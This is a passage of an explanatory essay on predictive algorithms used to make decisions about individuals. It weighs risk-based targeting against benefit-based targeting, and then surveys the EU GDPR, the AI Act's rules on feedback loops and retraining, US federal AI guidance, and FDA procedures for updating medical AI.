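These studies don't support a general rule. The people at highest risk seem to have gained most in Switzerland but not in New York, and the poorest households in Kenya did not gain most. An organisation without evidence about its own programme can't assume that ranking people by risk also ranks them by benefit.

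### Measuring something that points to an action

A risk score gives little guidance on which programme would suit a person. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a college that wants its first-year students to return for a second year. Midterm grades may predict well who will leave, but they don't show whether a student needs tutoring or money. A diagnostic mathematics test predicts less well but is a better guide to who needs a mathematics tutor. Parents' education may also be a good predictor, but the college can't change it.

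In the simplest model, a student returns only if she has enough time to study and has mastered the mathematics her course requires. Suppose a quarter of students lack the time and, independently, a quarter lack the mathematics. Of 160 students, 90 then have both, 30 lack only time, 30 lack only mathematics and 10 lack both. The college can give each student either tutoring or financial aid that lets her work fewer hours, but not both.

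| What the college knows about each student | Help it gives | Extra students who return |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she will leave, predicted perfectly | Tutoring for 70 | 30 |
| Whether she lacks time | Financial aid for 40 | 30 |
| Whether she has time but lacks mathematics | Tutoring for 30 | 30 |

A perfect prediction of who will leave is the least useful information here. It identifies all 70 students who need help, but tutoring doesn't benefit 40 of them because lack of time is all or part of their problem. If helping a student costs half as much as keeping one is worth, tutoring all 70 costs more than it gains, while the other two approaches gain more than they cost.

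Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, in yes-or-no models like this one, predicting the outcome is never the most valuable measurement for choosing what to do unless a single action is decisive for the outcome. The proof assumes that the college knows how time and mathematics combine to keep a student enrolled. Real colleges rarely know this and would have to learn it from trials or long experience. The Swiss simulation supports the practical point, since matching people to programmes achieved much more than reordering the queue.

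### The case against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that people should presume many of these systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. It defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then using that prediction to make a decision about them. The definition excludes PredPol, which selects places, and would exclude a Wisconsin scheme that directed money to whole schools.

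Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to using predictions to make decisions about people. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the recorded target may differ from what matters. The training data seldom match the people the system is later used on, and social outcomes are hard to predict. Accuracy differs between groups in ways that changing the algorithm can't fix. A proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save, and people learn to game the rule. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight consequential systems, and found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in each.

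The eight systems were chosen for their importance, so the result doesn't show how often such systems fail. The objections also vary in strength from case to case. In Wisconsin, for instance, dropout was fairly predictable, and the hard part was turning the predictions into useful help.

Wang and colleagues also reject Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that many policy problems need only a forecast. They say they have found no case where the best intervention could be chosen without a causal model. Their subject is decisions about individuals, so planning hospital beds for January, which may seem to need only a forecast, is not a counterexample.

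One reply is that human judgement should have to pass the same tests. A caseworker who sends people on a course because they look needy is also predicting risk and hoping for benefit, and she may be wrong about both. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased, and that it lets people decide without stating their goals. Studies from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany, cited by Zezulka and Genin, support the reply. In these studies, employment offices assigned jobseekers to programmes about as well as random assignment would have.

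Fixed rules are another alternative, but critics say that they are crude and that agencies rarely test them. Wang and colleagues reply that simple formulas staff can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning, and that agencies can test their rules. This is a good argument against needlessly complicated models, but it doesn't show that caseworkers or fixed rules choose people better than a model would.

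The useful comparison is between a model and whatever it would replace, judged by what happens to people under each. It seems reasonable to make the developer provide evidence of these outcomes, since one faulty model can affect every case in a country at once. But an office that has never checked its caseworkers' choices has little reason to assume that those choices are safer.

### Passing over the worst-off

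Choosing people by expected benefit can leave out those who are worst off. If the office offers the computer course, Anna gets no place, because the course would lower her 90% risk of long-term unemployment by only 5 points. Suppose it would help her so little because she has no childcare and couldn't take a job even with the new skills. Then the disadvantage that puts her at high risk also keeps her off the course. Haushofer and colleagues make a similar point about cash, suggesting that the barriers that stop the poorest households from using it well may be part of why they are poor.

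The office could give extra weight to people at high risk. Clara gains six times as much as Anna, so Anna should get Clara's place only if each point of risk reduction counts more than six times as much for her as for Clara. David gains twice as much as Boris, so Boris needs a weight above two. If the office gave Anna and Boris a weight of three, it would train Boris and Clara. Many people who want to favour the worst-off might accept a weight of three and reject a weight of seven, but predictions can't determine which weight is right.

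High predicted risk also doesn't reliably show who is worst off. Some of the students least likely to renew their financial aid had left college and may not have wanted it. An organisation that wants to favour people in hardship should measure hardship directly, because a convenient proxy can be misleading, as health spending was in American hospitals.

A ranking by benefit depends on the kind of help available. Anna gains least from the computer course but most from the language course. Athey and colleagues suggest writing different messages for students who don't respond to the usual reminders. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to the households that gain most from it while working to remove the barriers that hold back the most deprived.

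## What the law requires of systems that shape their own data

Wang and colleagues want developers to justify a predictive system before anyone uses it. European and American law mostly requires less. It covers how organisations test and document their predictions and how a person can challenge one, but it rarely requires evidence that people end up better off.

### When a score counts as a decision

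Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It plainly covers a bank that refuses applicants automatically, but it was less clear whether it covers a company that only calculates the score and leaves the refusal to the bank.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had told a refused loan applicant her score and roughly how scoring works. SCHUFA kept the weights secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to the law firm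 TLT, a different ruling would have left a gap, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring and the bank would have been unable to.

The Court treated this score as a decision because the bank's own decisions followed it so closely. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and advice at another, and the agency may not know which. The ruling also sets no percentage threshold for "draws strongly". Austria's employment service won its case partly because its advisers kept the final decision.

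According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the ruling makes Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, legislation authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. By contrast, the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows most automated decisions if the organisation informs the person and lets them respond, contest the decision and get a human to review it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The British rules apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", and an organisation judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

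In a later case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The CJEU ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would allow them to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as a duty to explain the procedure and principles, with no duty to disclose the algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator reviews the information and decides how much of it the customer receives.

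The Court suggested that a company could explain a score by showing how different personal data would have changed it. The van driver might then learn that she would have been offered a lower interest rate if her debts were smaller, but not that the higher rate itself makes her more likely to default. These rights also apply to one decision about one person at a time. The lender whose prices caused half of its defaults could explain every score truthfully without any single explanation revealing the feedback loop.

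### Predicting who will commit a crime

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Act's preamble gives examples such as nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

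The word "solely" leaves a lot of predictive policing outside the ban. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 generally exclude predictions about places, so a European city could still use maps like PredPol's. Chicago's list would be more likely to fall under the ban because it ranked individuals, but a police force might argue that a record of arrests is more than profiling. Tools that assess a person's risk of offending on wider grounds are legal but "high-risk", the Act's term for systems that must meet its detailed requirements.

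### Who has to control the loop

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs" influencing later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas where systems can be high-risk, which include education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring), law enforcement and the courts.

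The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the areas above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the wording on feedback loops unchanged.

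Developers also have little official guidance on how much they must do to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private lender's exemption has no end date. A lender might argue that fitting the same model to new loans every year does not change its design. If regulators accepted that argument, the loop could continue indefinitely outside the Act's high-risk rules.

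The phrase "possibly biased outputs" is another weak point, because the Act doesn't define bias. In the earlier lending example, the lender's prices caused two equally risky groups to default at different rates. A regulator could call the resulting scores biased, and the lender could reply that they were all accurate.

### Does yearly retraining count as learning?

It is unclear whether a bank that refits its model once a year has a system that "continues to learn". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the clause as covering only online learning, in which a model updates itself continuously as data arrive. Under that interpretation, the clause does not cover the bank's model, even though each version is trained on records that the previous version shaped.

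A broader reading is defensible because the Act regulates whole systems, and a bank's system arguably includes the yearly refit. Selective data can distort a yearly refit just as they distort a nightly one. The clause does not apply yet, so no court has had to choose between the readings.

The Act's rules on updates give developers a reason to prefer the broader reading. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the developer planned and documented in advance. A bank that used this exemption for its yearly refits would be accepting that its system continues to learn, and so would have to control feedback. But the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment, so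 the bank might avoid a new assessment without relying on the exemption.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a think tank with corporate members, treats routine retraining as one of the unclear cases. Its example is a retailer that regularly refits a recruitment model to the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift the model's performance across demographic groups. In another example, the retailer's staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The model stays the same, but the new decision rule changes the data that the next model will learn from. The system's provider, usually its developer, has the duty to control feedback, although a customer may set the rule that determines how strong the feedback is.

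Other parts of the Act narrow the gap. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This duty applies whether or not a system continues to learn, so it seems to cover yearly retraining. The 2026 amendments also let more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for such bias, but don't require them to do so.

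*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that feedback in systems that don't learn after release may still breach Article 15(1), which requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life. But requiring accuracy is a weak safeguard against feedback. In the hypothetical hospital that reserved treatment for likely survivors, the model's AUC rose while more patients died, and retraining then restored its calibration. The developer could truthfully declare the higher AUC and the restored calibration in the instructions for use, where the Act requires accuracy figures.

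### Justifying the target

The AI Act requires developers to document what a system is designed to optimise and what they assume their data measure. Under such a rule, the developer of the American health care algorithm would have had to state that it used spending as a measure of medical need. That might have exposed the mistake, but the Act doesn't require evidence that the chosen target is better than the alternatives. The documents go to regulators rather than the public.

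The Act treats effects on people mainly as risks to foresee. Developers must run a risk management process and monitor their systems after release. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and lenders must assess which groups it could harm and how. None of these duties requires anyone to compare what happens to people with and without the system.

American rules for the federal government come somewhat closer. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. That standard resembles the one in the SCHUFA ruling. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics or a qualitative analysis. An agency must stop using a system that fails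 the minimum requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The expected benefit is a forecast, and the memorandum does not require agencies to check it against a comparison group. The memorandum also doesn't bind private lenders or state bodies, such as the education department behind Wisconsin's dropout warnings.

| Rules | Feedback | Choice of target | Evidence of better outcomes |
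|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK rules on automated decisions | No specific duty | No specific duty | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Control biased loops if the system continues to learn; examine training data | Document it | Not required |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Monitor the system in use | State the system's purpose | State the expected benefit |
| US plans for updating medical AI | Test each planned update | Stay within the device's approved use | Show that the device remains safe and effective |

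The last row covers a system similar to the EU's exemption for planned changes. In 2022 Congress allowed makers of medical devices to get future changes approved in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed guidance in December 2024 on how this works for AI. The manufacturer submits a plan that lists the intended changes, explains how it will retrain and test the model, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

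Medical device law gives more weight to effects than most of the other rules do, but it doesn't always require a trial that measures patients' outcomes. Many devices reach the American market because they are similar enough to one already on sale. A plan for updating a model can also miss feedback if its tests measure only accuracy. For example, the retrained model that underestimated a drug's danger would pass a test on the latest records because it fits them better. A plan could prevent this by requiring a test on patients whose doctors had seen no score.

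Approving each product separately can also miss how one model affects another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update to the first system may improve its accuracy and stay within its approved plan, yet make the ward alarms less reliable.

### The case for stronger duties

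Regulators in some other fields examine the effects of a product or practice. The European Commission's case against Google relied partly on how much Google's ranking changes affected users' clicks, and drug makers generally have to show that a new drug works. A legislature could require similar evidence for predictive systems through published targets, impact trials and holdout groups.

Publishing the target would be the easiest of these measures. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk systems, in which developers must describe a system's purpose, the information it uses and its operating logic. An entry could describe a system as finding patients with complex needs without mentioning that it predicts spending. Requiring one more line that names the target would fix that. Companies may object that disclosure exposes trade secrets or helps people game the system, but the target reveals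 much less than the features and their weights, and it is often no secret. It is well known, for example, that lenders try to predict default.

Unless it runs an impact trial, an organisation can use a system for years without learning whether it helps. Wisconsin scored its pupils for more than a decade without settling that question. Where a government has to introduce a system in stages anyway, randomising the order adds little delay. Holdout groups would help later, when developers retrain the model.

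Cost is a serious objection to a duty to run trials. The European Union acknowledged in its 2026 amendments to the AI Act that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly postponed the problem. Requiring trials would add to the burden, and large companies could bear it more easily than small ones.

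Trials also take time. A bank needs three years to see how a three-year loan ends, and by then it may have replaced the model. The AI Act lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions before release, but normally for up to six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. Even with the extension, the test would be too short to observe many of the defaults on three-year loans.

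People may also lose a benefit while they wait. In the pre-eclampsia example, the holdout group would have about 20 extra cases. But a trial that is too small can miss a real benefit and lead a regulator to reject a useful system.

These objections are much stronger against a universal duty than against a selective one. A duty to publish targets seems justified for every high-risk system. Trials make most sense for public systems that cover many people who have no alternative. Holdout groups best suit models that developers retrain on outcomes the models have affected, provided that nobody in the group faces immediate danger. To limit delay, a regulator could permit a system provisionally and let the permission expire unless the operator produces results.

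Most of these duties would have to fall on the organisation that uses the predictions. A software company can state which outcome its model predicts, but it can't randomise which schools receive its scores or find out what teachers do with them. A small school district would struggle to run a trial alone, so the state would probably have to organise one across many districts.
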